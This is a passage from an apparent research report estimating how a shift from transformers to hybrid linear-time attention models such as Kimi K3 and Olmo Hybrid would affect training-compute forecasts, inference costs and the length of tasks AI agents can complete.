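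Moonshot AI had to change the layer to make this work. In Kimi Linear, a channel could lose almost all its contents at a single token. The chunkwise calculation divides by the accumulated decay, and dividing by a number close to zero can give a result too large for the chip to represent. K3 therefore makes each channel keep at least e⁻⁵, or 0.67%, of its contents at every token. Over 16 tokens, the division can then enlarge a number by a factor of at most e⁸⁰, about 5.5 × 10³⁴, which is below the maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for the 16-bit format common in AI chips.

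Reusing stored prompts was harder, because it depends on saved copies of the state. *A Preview of Production-Scale Kimi K3 Support on vLLM* explains that vLLM used to save states in blocks of several thousand tokens and could reuse a prompt only up to the end of a full block, so two requests could share almost their whole prompt and still have nothing to reuse. The new version can save and match a state partway through a block, and it copies the state before a new request changes it. vLLM's developers built this with Moonshot AI's help, and other hybrid models can use it too.

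The state can also take more memory than it saves when texts are short. codepointer calculates that K3's linear-time layers take about 222 mebibytes per conversation at 16-bit precision, so for texts under about 2,900 tokens the model needs more memory than it would with compressed attention in every layer. Storing the state at 32-bit precision, as vLLM does, roughly doubles that threshold. A deployment guide, *GLM-5.3-Flash · NVFP4*, warns that on a server with little memory, the states rather than the KV cache limit how many requests the model can handle at once.

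### Post-training and conversion

Reinforcement learning took more compute for Olmo Hybrid than for the 7-billion-parameter transformer, even though post-training should be one of the best uses for hybrids. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many long attempts at a task, and the training process reinforces the successful ones. A hybrid's smaller cache should reduce the compute needed for those attempts. But Nathan Lambert, who helped to train Olmo Hybrid, writes in Interconnects that the team had to turn off several optimisations in vLLM and store the state at higher precision to get reliable results. These changes slowed the software enough to outweigh the benefit of the smaller cache.

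Lambert expected the open-source tools to need another three to six months. Moonshot AI trained K3.1 Pro with reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas, which shows that a company able to write its own software can overcome these problems.

Training data may be a more lasting problem. Much of Olmo Hybrid's post-training data consisted of stronger models' answers, which it learned to imitate. Lambert suspects that models with different architectures learn best from different teacher models, so a developer that changes architecture may have to choose its data again.

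Developers can avoid a full pretraining run by converting a transformer they already have. Wang, Paliotta and colleagues showed one method in *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024). They replaced three quarters of a trained transformer's attention layers with Mamba layers, and copied the old query, key and value weights into the corresponding parts of the new layers. They then trained the new model to match the original's output probabilities, a technique called distillation. The resulting hybrid performed about as well as the original on tests of conversation.

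Subquadratic also converted an existing model by replacing the full attention in an open-weight transformer with its own sparse attention and training the result on about a trillion more tokens. That is a small fraction of the tens of trillions used to pretrain some recent models, so a company could probably change the attention in its products within months if it saw a clear advantage. Conversion makes the model cheaper to run, but the developer gains none of the training efficiency that a hybrid might have offered from the start, because it has already paid to pretrain the transformer.

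### What do prices reveal about closed models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not disclosed the architectures of their current leading models. Google described Gemini 2.5 in 2025 as a mixture-of-experts transformer, but such a model could use many kinds of attention. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 has five sliding-window attention layers for each full-attention layer, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss alternates the two. Sliding-window layers run in linear time, though they have no recurrent state. The companies may have made different choices for their best models.

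Lambert gave about even odds that at least one of the three companies' leading models uses recurrent layers, but called this a total guess. He reasoned that the savings would be hard to ignore if they held at that scale, but that the companies might already have something equally efficient.

Prices provide a little evidence. If prices were proportional to computation, each input token for the example 70-billion-parameter transformer would cost about 5.4 times as much in a prompt of a million tokens as in one of 100,000. The ratio would be 2.7 for a three-to-one hybrid, and a purely linear-time model would have the same price per token at both lengths. In 2025, Google charged twice as much per input token for Gemini 2.5 Pro when a prompt exceeded 200,000 tokens, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4. That increase is smaller than even the hybrid's, but it doesn't show that either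 model was a hybrid, because a mixture of experts divides its computation in different proportions and a provider can spread the cost of long prompts over all its customers.

A flat price is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that long prompts are cheap to process or that few customers send them. Competition also affects prices. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. K3 had cost $3 and $15, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Savings from sparse attention may explain part of that one-third cut, but Moonshot AI may also have accepted a lower profit.

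Speed would be a better clue than price. As context grows, the time a model takes to produce each token rises more steeply under full attention than in a hybrid, and a provider cannot average that delay across customers as it can a price. But outsiders would still struggle to tell a hybrid from a model with sparse attention, because sparse attention also makes the time per token rise more slowly.

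### A wager on the transformer

Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether transformers will still lead at the start of 2027. Rush, who co-wrote *The Mamba in the Llama*, bet against transformers. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* gives the proposition as "On January 1, 2027, a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state ..."

Forecasters have disagreed about the outcome. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the probability that Frankle wins rose to 64%, from 56% in an earlier version of the market. Nineteen forecasters put the probability at 98% on a similar Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024).

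The result of the bet may depend on what "Transformer-like" means. One Manifold user asked early on how hybrids such as Jamba would be treated. If a model with attention in a quarter of its layers counts, Frankle is almost certain to win, since every leading model with a published design still uses some attention. Otherwise, the judges would need to know how Claude, GPT and Gemini work.

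## How much would a shift move forecasts of training and inference compute?

A switch from transformers to hybrids would bring forecasts of effective training compute forward by between two weeks and three months, if it moved them at all. Most experiments with well-tuned hybrids show savings of 10 to 50% in training compute, and effective compute is growing so fast that developers would soon make up that difference without switching. Inference could benefit more, because a hybrid can process very long texts at about a quarter of the cost. Total spending on inference probably wouldn't fall, though, since people tend to use more of a service when it gets cheaper.

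### How fast effective compute grows

Forecasts based on compute combine two yearly growth factors. If developers use c times as much physical compute for training each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of a, effective compute grows each year by

G = c × a

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts c at 5 for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Spending on training grows 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, which multiply to 5.2. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. The largest training runs therefore can't keep growing this fast indefinitely, because they would need an ever larger share of the world's chips.

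The efficiency factor a is much less certain. The usual value of 3 is rounded from Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. Epoch AI's February literature review found central estimates from 3 to about 20, with uncertainty ranges that together spanned 1.1 to 300. Researchers derive these figures from published models, but they often don't know how much compute a model took to train. One common method also assumes that all labs have equally good techniques at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

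Several well-known estimates cluster around a factor of 3 per year, but they don't all measure the same quantity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which costs halve every six to eight months. Two measure training efficiency, and the third measures the cost of running finished models.

Small experiments give lower values. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* analyses a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The results imply gains of about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, with the training data held constant. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models combining model recipes and data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer recipes, which include architecture, optimiser and training settings, improved efficiency 1.24-fold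 a year, and newer data improved it 1.51-fold. Experiments this small can miss gains that appear only in large models or long contexts, so they don't rule out a value of 3.

### Converting a multiplier into time

With c at 5 and a at 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Suppose a new architecture multiplies effective compute by m on the day developers adopt it. The old trend would have reached the same level after t years, where Gᵗ = m, so the forecast moves forward by

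t = ln m / ln G

For a gain of 1.8, the formula gives 0.588 / 2.708 = 0.217 years, or 2.6 months. The table applies it to several measured gains, with a set to 3, to 10 (Epoch AI's best guess), and to 1.6 (the contest's figure).

| Gain | What it stands for | a = 3 (G = 15) | a = 10 (G = 50) | a = 1.6 (G = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | Kimi Linear against a full-attention transformer | 20 days | 14 days | 26 days |
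| 1.5 | Olmo Hybrid 7B against Olmo 3 7B, at equal loss on web text | 1.8 months | 1.2 months | 2.3 months |
| 1.8 | Olmo scaling fits, if only the data constant differs | 2.6 months | 1.8 months | 3.4 months |
| 2.5 | Kimi K3's whole recipe against Kimi K2's | 4.1 months | 2.8 months | 5.3 months |
| 10 | Early reasoning models against ordinary ones | 10 months | 7 months | 13 months |

The last row uses a rough estimate, listed in Epoch AI's review, of how much reasoning training improved efficiency on science and mathematics benchmarks. That estimate is unrelated to linear-time models, and no experiment has found a tenfold reduction in training compute from replacing attention.

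Only part of K3's 2.5-fold gain comes from linear attention. Moonshot AI also credits Attention Residuals (a change to how information passes between layers), a mixture of experts that uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and better data and training methods. If the linear-time layers contributed the same factor of 1.16 as in Kimi Linear, the other changes contributed a factor of about 2.2, and linear attention accounts for 20 days of the four months.

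The same gain equals more months of progress when growth is slower. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as fast as chip sales, and methods kept improving threefold a year, the 1.8-fold gain would equal 3.5 months of progress. If physical compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at that rate, it would equal 6.4 months. A new architecture could therefore matter much more after a boom in chip production than during one.

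### Counting the same gain twice

The formula treats the new architecture's gain as additional to the existing trend, but past changes of architecture helped produce that trend. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that leading companies frequently find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes about 2-fold, and rarely about 10-fold. Six 1.2-fold gains multiply to about threefold, so a forecaster who assumes threefold progress a year is already assuming the equivalent of one 1.2-fold gain every two months. Kimi Linear's gain of 1.16-fold is slightly smaller than one of these.

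Kimi K3 came about a year after K2, and its whole redesign brought a 2.5-fold gain, a little less than the trend of threefold progress per year. Moonshot AI needed linear attention and several other improvements just to stay near that trend. If other developers are in the same position, adopting hybrids would help progress keep pace with existing forecasts but would not be a reason to move those forecasts earlier.

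The gain from a hybrid looks large compared with the usual progress in model recipes. At the 1.24-fold yearly rate that Dwarkesh Podcast reports, a gain of 1.16 equals eight months of that progress, and a gain of 1.8 equals more than two and a half years. But recipes contributed only a 3.7-fold gain over the six years, compared with 12-fold from data. Patel and Han also argue that new recipes were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, which a measure of efficiency leaves out.

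The gains from different improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from each of several changes made since the LSTM. Multiplied together, these gains came to a factor of 21.7, but a model that combined the changes gained only a factor of 7.9. A saving measured against a plain transformer may likewise be smaller in a model that already has other improvements.

The data that forecasters extrapolate from may also already include some of the gain. Several developers have trained hybrids since 2025, and the leading closed models may use recurrent layers too, though outsiders don't know whether they do. The times in the table are therefore better read as upper limits than as central estimates, as long as the new architecture improves only a constant factor.

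### What a better exponent would do

A better constant moves a forecast forward once, whereas a better exponent makes every later year of progress faster. The move from LSTMs to transformers shows how much this can matter. Gundlach and colleagues found that, above an irreducible level of 1.9, loss fell in proportion to

C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs

where C is training compute. By these fits, every tenfold increase in an LSTM's budget multiplies the transformer's advantage by 10^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about 1.9. The researchers estimate that the advantage was 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, they estimate that moving from an LSTM to an early transformer saved 352-fold.

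They then reconstructed the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 as 3,360-fold, multiplying 352 from the transformer, 3.7 from a better balance between parameters and training tokens, and about 2.6 from everything else they counted. The transformer accounts for 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale, so most of the measured progress came from using more compute with that one invention.

The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that mixture-of-experts transformers of growing size would appear to gain about 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM, even if nobody invented anything new. They would show a constant twofold gain over an ordinary transformer.

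It also means that c and a are not independent. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7 if training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. A shortage of chips could thus slow both factors in the forecast.

These figures are sensitive to how the gain is estimated. Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which put the total gain at about 21,400-fold, more than six times the current figure. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the fit fixed at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

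To apply the same reasoning to a future architecture, suppose it raises the exponent on compute from γ to γ′ and other improvements work equally well with it. Measured in units of the old architecture, effective compute then grows each year by

G^(γ′/γ)

An improvement as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers gives γ′/γ = 1.39, so the forecast would move forward by 4.7 months for every year. Within seven months, this would move the forecast more than a constant 1.8-fold saving would. A small improvement, such as raising the exponent from 0.110 to 0.115, would move the forecast by only about 17 days a year.

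Existing experiments give no reason to expect such an improvement from hybrids. When developers divide compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the exponent on compute is αβ/(α + β). Central estimates from Merrill and colleagues give 0.115 for the transformer, 0.111 for the hybrid and 0.101 for the purely linear model. If anything, these estimates are unfavourable to linear-time designs, but the differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in the fits.

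Research on mixtures of experts suggests that a single multiplier can understate an architecture's advantage at scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated the advantage of mixtures of experts over dense models as a constant factor of two. But Forethought cites one study that estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grew with compute.

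Forethought also argues that a strongly scale-dependent improvement gets harder to overlook as budgets grow, because even a poor implementation eventually beats a well-tuned older method. Moonshot AI has trained K3, a hybrid with 2.8 trillion parameters. If hybrids' advantage over transformers grew with scale as quickly as transformers' advantage over LSTMs did, that should have been fairly obvious from K3's results. Instead, K3 performed slightly worse than the best closed models. This is only weak evidence against such an advantage, since nobody has trained a matching transformer and the closed models may also be hybrids.

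### If training data runs short

A model that needs fewer tokens saves data as well as compute, and data may be harder to obtain than compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's analysis points out that most of the data sets it tested were selections from the same web archive, and that filtering a fixed archive can improve it only so much.

The time this saving buys depends on how fast demand for data grows. If parameters and tokens grow in proportion, fivefold growth in compute raises the number of tokens needed by √5, or about 2.2-fold a year. An architecture that makes each token worth 1.5 would then postpone a shortage by

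ln 1.5 / ln 2.24 ≈ 0.5 years

or six months. At 1.8, the delay would be almost nine months. Both figures are about three times as large as the corresponding figures for effective compute, because demand for data grows more slowly.

A shortage would also slow the trend. If data stopped improving but model recipes kept improving 1.24-fold a year, G would drop from 15 to 6.2, and a 1.8-fold saving would be worth 3.9 months instead of 2.6.

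Two considerations weaken this case for hybrids. According to Patel and Han, developers train leading models on up to 100 times as much text as is optimal for their compute budget, and data efficiency matters less at that point. Developers can also generate synthetic text or rely more on reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow accelerating AI progress but not stop it.

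### Reinforcement learning with long outputs

A hybrid's smaller cache should also make reinforcement learning cheaper. The total saving depends on how much of the training budget goes on writing attempts at tasks. If that share is f and a new architecture makes writing k times cheaper, the whole training process becomes cheaper by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

With a fourfold saving, about the most that a three-to-one hybrid can achieve by shrinking the cache, the results are as follows.

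| Share of training cost spent on long outputs | Overall gain | Time at G = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.18 | 22 days |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.1 months |
| 80% | 2.5 | 4.1 months |

A developer that spends half its training budget on long outputs would therefore gain more from the saving on those outputs than from Kimi Linear's more efficient pretraining, and could get both gains. The leading companies don't publish what share of their training budgets goes to long outputs. The saving would also be less than fourfold at ordinary task lengths, and Olmo Hybrid's developers lost it because their software was too slow.

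Forecasts that count only FLOP would miss much of this gain, because a smaller cache can cut chip-hours much more than it cuts operations. Multi-query attention, in which all of a layer's queries share one set of keys and values, is a precedent. Josephson's team found that it saved no training compute in a small model. It was useful because it saved memory, which became important as models grew.

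### Inference and the demand for memory

The price of AI output falls quickly even without a change of architecture. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributed about a threefold yearly decline to better algorithms, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

A fourfold saving from hybrids equals about 15 months of that algorithmic progress, or 7 to 10 months of the overall fall in price. This is a much larger shift than in training, but it applies only to very long contexts. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a transformer needs 1.6 times as much computation as a hybrid on a text of 100,000 tokens, but only about 5% more on one of 8,000.

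However, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), of SemiAnalysis, report that agents working through many turns with long contexts now account for most of the traffic that AI providers handle. That makes memory an important limit. Epoch AI has started to publish an index of inference capacity that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Hardware makers are already relieving the shortage that hybrids would relieve. At 4.6-fold growth per year, a fourfold saving equals about 11 months of growth.

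The effect on worldwide demand for chips would be smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, a large part of the world's AI computing power belongs to users other than frontier labs. Some of it probably runs image, biology, robotics and recommendation systems, which have different needs from a chatbot with a million-token context.

A shift could matter more for memory chips than for any other component. Alderson, in *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, notes that the price of one type of ordinary computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. A rise that steep suggests that memory can limit data centre construction. The evidence is weak, though, because it is a single price from a personal blog, and AI servers keep most of their active data in a different, faster type of memory.

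A shift would greatly reduce the hardware needed for a fixed amount of work. In the 70-billion-parameter example, ten conversations of a million tokens each need five servers with full attention and one with a hybrid. But the parameters would take as much memory as before. K3's parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. Providers also have a reason to keep buying memory, since larger batches make each conversation cheaper.

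### Would cheaper long contexts reduce spending?

Whether total spending falls depends on how strongly users respond to the price. If the price falls by a factor of k and use grows by k^ε, spending changes by a factor of

k^(ε−1)

The exponent ε is the elasticity of demand. After a fourfold fall in price, spending halves if ε is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and doubles if it is 1.5.

Recent history suggests that the price elasticity of demand is above 1. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply. Anthropic's computing bill rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These figures cannot isolate the effect of price, because models also became far more capable and attracted customers who would not have wanted the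 older ones at any price.

Amodei expects the same response in training. He says, in a passage Josephson quotes, that companies put all their savings from greater efficiency into training smarter models, and that only their finances limit their spending. If he is right, a hybrid that halved the compute needed to train a given model would raise the forecast of effective compute but leave the forecast of physical training compute unchanged.

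In the short run, supply matters more than elasticity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A provider that already turns work away can use a more efficient model to accept more of it and still buy as many chips. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* describes technology workers competing to use the most tokens, a habit known as "tokenmaxxing". Some of that use would probably disappear if the workers had to pay for it, so present demand may overstate what customers would buy at full price.

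Users can also respond by giving models longer texts, which can cancel a hybrid's saving in computation. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a hybrid that reads two million tokens needs about 10% more computation in total than a transformer that reads one million. The memory saving takes a longer text to cancel. The cache grows only in proportion to length, so the text would have to be four times as long before the hybrid's cache was as large as the transformer's. Most of the businesses Subquadratic works with still stop at 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, so for now any extra use is more likely to come from running more agents than from giving each one a longer text.

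## Would agents be able to complete longer tasks?

A shift to hybrids would probably let agents complete modestly longer tasks, mainly because training them on longer attempts would take less compute. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of agents that differ only in architecture, so this forecast rests on calculations and indirect evidence. Agents already avoid most of the computation that a long history would require by summarising it, and some known obstacles to longer tasks, such as weak judgement and poor vision, have little to do with attention. A purely linear-time agent could do worse than a transformer if it forgot details it needed later.

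### How fast are time horizons growing?

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At this rate, time horizons grow tenfold a year, so if the trend continued, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

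The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. In January, METR (2026) put the usual error bars on a horizon at a factor of about two in each direction. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the growth rate.

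Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually, partly because models perceive images poorly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update also included tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

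Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work are much shorter than the trend suggests. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own research and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 equals about 18 months of growth at METR's rate. The gap is too large to ignore, although some of it may arise because Naam inferred the METR figures from a general index of model ability.

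### Why a horizon is not a context length

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how much text a model reads. METR pays skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. A mathematician might spend 27 hours on a two-page proof, while a programmer might spend the same time tracing a fault through millions of words of code and logs. Both tasks have the same length on METR's scale, but only the second needs a long context.

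METR also limits the number of tokens an agent may use and checks that the limit was high enough. Cheaper tokens alone therefore do little to improve a model's result on this measure.

METR's tasks are self-contained, so neither the contractors nor the agents need to know a project's history. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Most professional work draws on earlier conversations and familiar code, and a model that could read all of that with little compute might improve more at such work than on METR's tests. This could narrow the gap that Naam describes, but only if missing context causes much of it. METR points to scoring as another cause, since agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

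### Errors, forgetting and cost

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why agents fail at long tasks in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its probability of finishing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% time horizon. Success decays like a radioactive substance with half-life T, so the model also predicts the horizon at higher success rates.

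| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | With a 50% horizon of 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 0.014 | 23 minutes |

The last row is an extrapolation, because METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon.

Later data from METR show that chance mistakes are only part of the explanation. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt succeeded independently with the probability given by Ord's formula, six attempts would all end the same way on at most 7% of these tasks. The formula may still describe the average success rate, but an agent's failures are concentrated in tasks that it lacks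 the skill to do.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated such skills from plain execution in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn the prompt named some words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a model fails only by carrying out a step wrongly. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is

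ln 0.5 / ln p

If each step succeeds independently and any error fails the task, an agent has about a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 steps at 99.9% and 6,931 steps at 99.99%. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step can therefore let an agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

Large models kept the total correct for many more turns than small ones, even when the small ones were almost perfect on a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the history, models made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the problem. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

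Keeping the entire history is therefore not always an advantage. A summary or a decayed state may drop old mistakes along with useful facts. The dictionary task would suit a comparison of architectures because it combines recall with tracking a value that changes at every step. However, the main open models in the study, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, were transformers.

Ord's model can be used to estimate how far better memory would extend an agent's time horizon. If lost information causes a tenth of an agent's failures, a model that never lost any would have an 11% longer horizon. At the current trend, horizons grow that much in about 17 days. If lost information causes half of the failures, the horizon would double, which is equivalent to 3.6 months of progress. Poor judgement and missing skills also cause some failures, so the second estimate is probably too high.

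### What a 5-million-token run costs

Suppose an agent works through 5 million tokens of instructions, code, test results and its own reasoning. For the 70-billion-parameter example model, the table shows the average computation per token, relative to the computation that uses the weights, and the peak memory per conversation.

| Method | Computation per token | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, whole history | 48 | 1,640 GB |
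| 3-to-1 hybrid, whole history | 12.7 | 410 GB |
| Full attention, summary every 200,000 tokens | 2.9 | 66 GB |
| 3-to-1 hybrid, summary every 200,000 tokens | 1.5 | 16 GB |
| Purely linear-time, whole history | 1.0 | 0.17 GB |

Unlike the agent in the first row, real agents don't keep all their earlier text in context. When the context nears its limit, the software running the agent usually prompts the model to summarise its progress, deletes the old text and continues from the summary. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, the average token attends to about 100,000 earlier ones instead of 2.5 million. Writing the summaries adds little computation, since 24 summaries of 5,000 tokens each make up only 2.4% of the run's tokens.

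A transformer that summarises its history, which is the usual method, therefore needs 2.9 times as much computation as a purely linear-time model. A transformer that keeps its whole history would need 48 times as much, but nobody uses that method. A hybrid that keeps its whole history needs over four times as much computation as a transformer that summarises. If attention took an eighth of the usual computation, as it roughly does in DeepSeek's sparse design, a transformer that summarises would need only 1.2 times as much computation as a linear-time model, so switching to the linear-time model would save little.

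A hybrid can instead use the computation and memory it saves to support a longer window. With a summary every 800,000 tokens, it needs the same computation and memory as the transformer does with one every 200,000. The run then requires 6 summaries instead of 24. If each summary had, for illustration, a 2% chance of losing something essential, the probability of completing the run without such a loss would rise from 62% to 89%. An agent can often recover what a summary omitted by opening the file again.

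These ratios apply only if the server processes each token once. In practice, an agent sends a new request after every action, with its history attached. According to codepointer's account of Kimi K3's technical report, a typical coding request in a million-token context has 400,000 tokens of history and 4,000 new ones. If the server still has the cache for that history, it processes only the 4,000 new tokens. Otherwise it has to process all 404,000, about a hundred times as many. Losing the cache can add more computation than any change of architecture saves, and smaller caches help mainly because a server can keep more of them.

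Cost rarely stops an agent from finishing one task. On an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, at $2 an hour, the arithmetic would cost about $1 for the purely linear-time run, about $3 for the summarising transformer, and about $47 for full attention over the whole history. Memory traffic would raise these figures, especially for the larger caches. By comparison, a programmer paid $100 an hour would cost $2,700 for a 27-hour task.

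### Where longer tasks could come from

The most direct benefit would be that agents no longer had to summarize their context, but the one relevant test showed no gain from this. Kimi K3 scored slightly better on BrowseComp, a web research test, when it condensed its context than when it kept up to a million tokens. codepointer treats the small difference as a success for K3's attention design, because the model stayed accurate over so much text. IntuitionLabs, an AI company that reviewed the same results, concludes that a managed context can match or exceed a longer one. Both runs used the same model, so they don't show whether a transformer would have done as well.

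Web research is also easy to summarise, because the agent can note which leads it has ruled out. Debugging may be harder to summarise, since an error message that seemed irrelevant can become important hours later. Alex Whedon of Subquadratic, which sells long-context models, told Dotson that the company's customers could improve their existing applications by supplying much more information, but the article gives no measurements.

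Training offers a stronger case, because the computing resources needed for long attempts limit how long a task an agent can practise on. According to codepointer's summary, Moonshot AI could run reinforcement learning with million-token contexts on a few hundred chips. Codepointer attributes this partly to the fixed-size state and partly to moving unused cache to ordinary computer memory.

Long attempts also finish at very different times. Moonshot AI's system pauses once a set share of them is complete, updates the model, and lets the unfinished attempts resume in the next round. Each attempt runs on its own virtual computer, which the system can stop in 133 milliseconds and restart in 49. The company created more than 51 million of these computers for training and evaluation. The model's own computation can take up about 98% of a virtual computer's lifetime, so a model that needs less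 computation would be valuable, but long training also requires a lot of engineering besides a new kind of layer.

Subquadratic likewise found that further training on long texts, which its efficient attention made practical, was its most effective way to improve retrieval from them. But nobody has shown how much such training lengthens the tasks an agent can complete.

Cheaper runs also let users attempt a task several times and keep the best result. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* puts K3's best BrowseComp result at $2.03 per task, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the 5-million-token example, a user could run a purely linear-time model about three times for the price of one run of a summarising transformer. Under Ord's model, three independent attempts raise the 50% horizon 2.3-fold, provided that the user can recognise a correct result. The METR trend takes about four months to produce the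 same increase. A hybrid with the same summaries allows two attempts for that price, which gives a gain equal to three months of the trend.

Real gains would be smaller because attempts are not independent. If an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on a third and has even odds on the rest, three attempts raise its success rate from 50% to 62.5%. If it had even odds on every task and its attempts were independent, three attempts would raise the rate to 87.5%. Extra attempts can help when an agent fails by chance, but not when it lacks a skill the task requires. They help least on tasks that need judgement, where users may struggle to tell which attempt was best.

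### What an agent might forget

A fixed-size state could lose a file's exact name, the value of a setting or an instruction from the beginning of the run. To keep half of a stored value for 5 million tokens, a channel that decays can lose only about one part in seven million per token. A model can learn to preserve a few channels this well, but only if its training includes tasks that reward it for remembering information that long.

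Summaries and linear-time states both lose information. A 5,000-token summary has room for perhaps a thousand file names if it contains nothing else. At the recall rate that Lindqvist and Orvieto measured, each of Olmo Hybrid's 24 linear-time layers could hold about 15,000 simple pairs. The state has more room, but names stored in it can blur, and the model writes to it automatically at every token. When writing a summary, the model can select what it will need and copy names exactly.

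Agents can also keep notes in files, search a codebase again or ask another agent to look something up. K3's training used configurable software with modules for context management, memory and subagents, so the model could practise using them. The software can repeat the user's original instructions after each summary so they aren't lost, whatever the model's architecture. External memory helps less when the agent doesn't detect that it has forgotten something. A model that recalls the file "test_config" as "config_test" may create a second file instead of searching for the first.

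Forgetting would matter more as agents improve in other ways. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step for reasons other than memory, and forgetting raises that chance by 0.1 percentage points for every thousand steps already taken. The agent would have a 50% chance of completing about 545 steps, compared with 693 without forgetting, a loss of 21%. If better training made the other mistakes ten times rarer, an agent with perfect memory would reach 6,931 steps at the same success rate, but the forgetful one would reach only about 1,080, a loss of 84%. A weakness that barely affects today's scores could therefore flatten the trend later if it worsens with task length and training does not repair it. That might happen in a purely linear-time model, whereas a hybrid's attention layers still hold the exact text until the software deletes it.

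### How hybrids do on long tasks

Kimi K3 provides the best evidence that linear-time layers do not prevent an agent from completing long tasks. The table gives scores from Kimi K3's model card on four programming benchmarks, including SWE-Marathon, which consists of long software-engineering tasks.

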